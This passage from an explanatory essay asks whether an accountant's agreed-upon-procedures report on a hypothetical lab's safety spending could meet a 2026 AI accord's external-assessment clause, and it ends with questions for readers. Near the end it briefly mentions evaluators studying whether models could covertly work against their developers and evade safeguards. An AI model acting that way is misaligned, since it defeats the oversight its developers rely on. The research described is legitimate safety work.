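Under AT 201, the parties named in the report also accept the risk of misunderstanding findings that the practitioner has reported properly. That is fair to an investor who discussed the procedures with the practitioner and agreed to them, but it would be much less fair to a member of the public who reads Lab A's report online. AT 201 avoids this problem by restricting the report to the named parties, whereas a general-use report under the AICPA's current standard has to rely on warnings.

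### Could Lab A's report satisfy the White House accord?

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence gives developers a new reason to describe an accountant's report as an audit. President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. Each company committed to internal controls over its models, a team to make sure they work, an outside assessment, and oversight by an independent committee of its board.

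*White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026) quotes the accord's clause on outside assessment. Each company agrees to work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator", who is to assess whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". The controls concern what the models can do and whether they behave as the company wants, with particular attention to cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and unintended access to computer systems.

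Suppose Lab A adopted the same commitments and announced, "An outside accounting firm has reviewed our safety budget, as the White House accord requires." The announcement would be wrong because Lab A's report covers spending, while the clause is about controls. A developer could spend 15 percent of its research budget on safety and still have no working control to stop a model from breaking into another company's systems. It could also have excellent controls and spend very little on research.

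A procedures report on the controls themselves would be easier to mistake for assurance. Lab A could ask a practitioner to compare the date of the signed biosecurity test report with the release date for each of 20 models it released last year. The practitioner might find that 19 reports were dated before release and one was dated two days after. This would help show whether Lab A follows its own process, but not whether the tests would detect a dangerous model. The practitioner also couldn't add that the control was operating as intended, because that would be a conclusion.

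The clause in the accord gives the outside party the job of assessing the controls, and a practitioner who only reports findings leaves that job to somebody else. The more natural reading is that findings could contribute to the assessment but could not replace it. A developer might argue that its board committee could read the findings and reach the conclusion itself. The accord doesn't expressly rule this out, since the signatories didn't specify that the outside party must give an opinion.

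It is unclear whether anyone would object if a developer took the looser view. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord is not legally binding, carries no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance. The accord also contains no detailed standards for what an auditor must test. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the companies have agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. They could use those meetings to decide whether a report without a conclusion counts.

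The accord doesn't define independence either, which Desai (2026) complains about in *Schellman CEO*. She warns that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour, and that customers might mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain business from stricter rules, but her warning applies to Lab A's report, which contains limited findings of this kind.

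In a public letter quoted in The Standard's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, more than 100 AI researchers proposed minimum conditions for evaluators. Frontier AI companies should not own or govern them or have other significant commercial business with them, and none of their payment should depend on what they find. An accounting firm that earned large consulting fees from Lab A would fail the condition on other business, though ISRS 4400 might still let it sign a report.

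So far, the signatories have turned to technical evaluators for this work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun to receive access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and with Accenture, the consulting company. Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work directly but thinks long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources, The Standard reported. OpenAI has signed agreements with four evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, and has linked their work to the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will study whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this.

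This work is much closer than any budget check to what the clause describes. It also makes a misleading comparison more likely. If one developer publishes METR's assessment of its safeguards and another publishes an accountant's findings on its spending, a newspaper could accurately report that both have had outside reviews.

### Questions to ask about any such report

- **Does the practitioner give an opinion, or only findings?** If there are only findings, a statement that accountants "verified" the safety share came from somebody else.
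- **Who agreed to the procedures, and did anyone change or drop one after the work began?** A report that is silent about changes may still have had some.
- **Which line of the budget is largest, and what did the practitioner do to check it?** For Lab A this is computing, where the practitioner compared the project codes of 40 jobs with a list.
- **How many items did the practitioner select, out of how many, and who picked them?**
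- **Who wrote the definition of safety, where can outsiders read it, and how does it differ from last year's?**
- **Which independence rules did the firm follow, and what other business does it have with the developer?**
- **If the developer's claim were false, which procedure would have produced an exception?** If Lab A had invented a tenth of its safety staff, the payroll check would very probably have exposed it. If Lab A had put a product team's project on the approved safety list, all five procedures could have come back clean.
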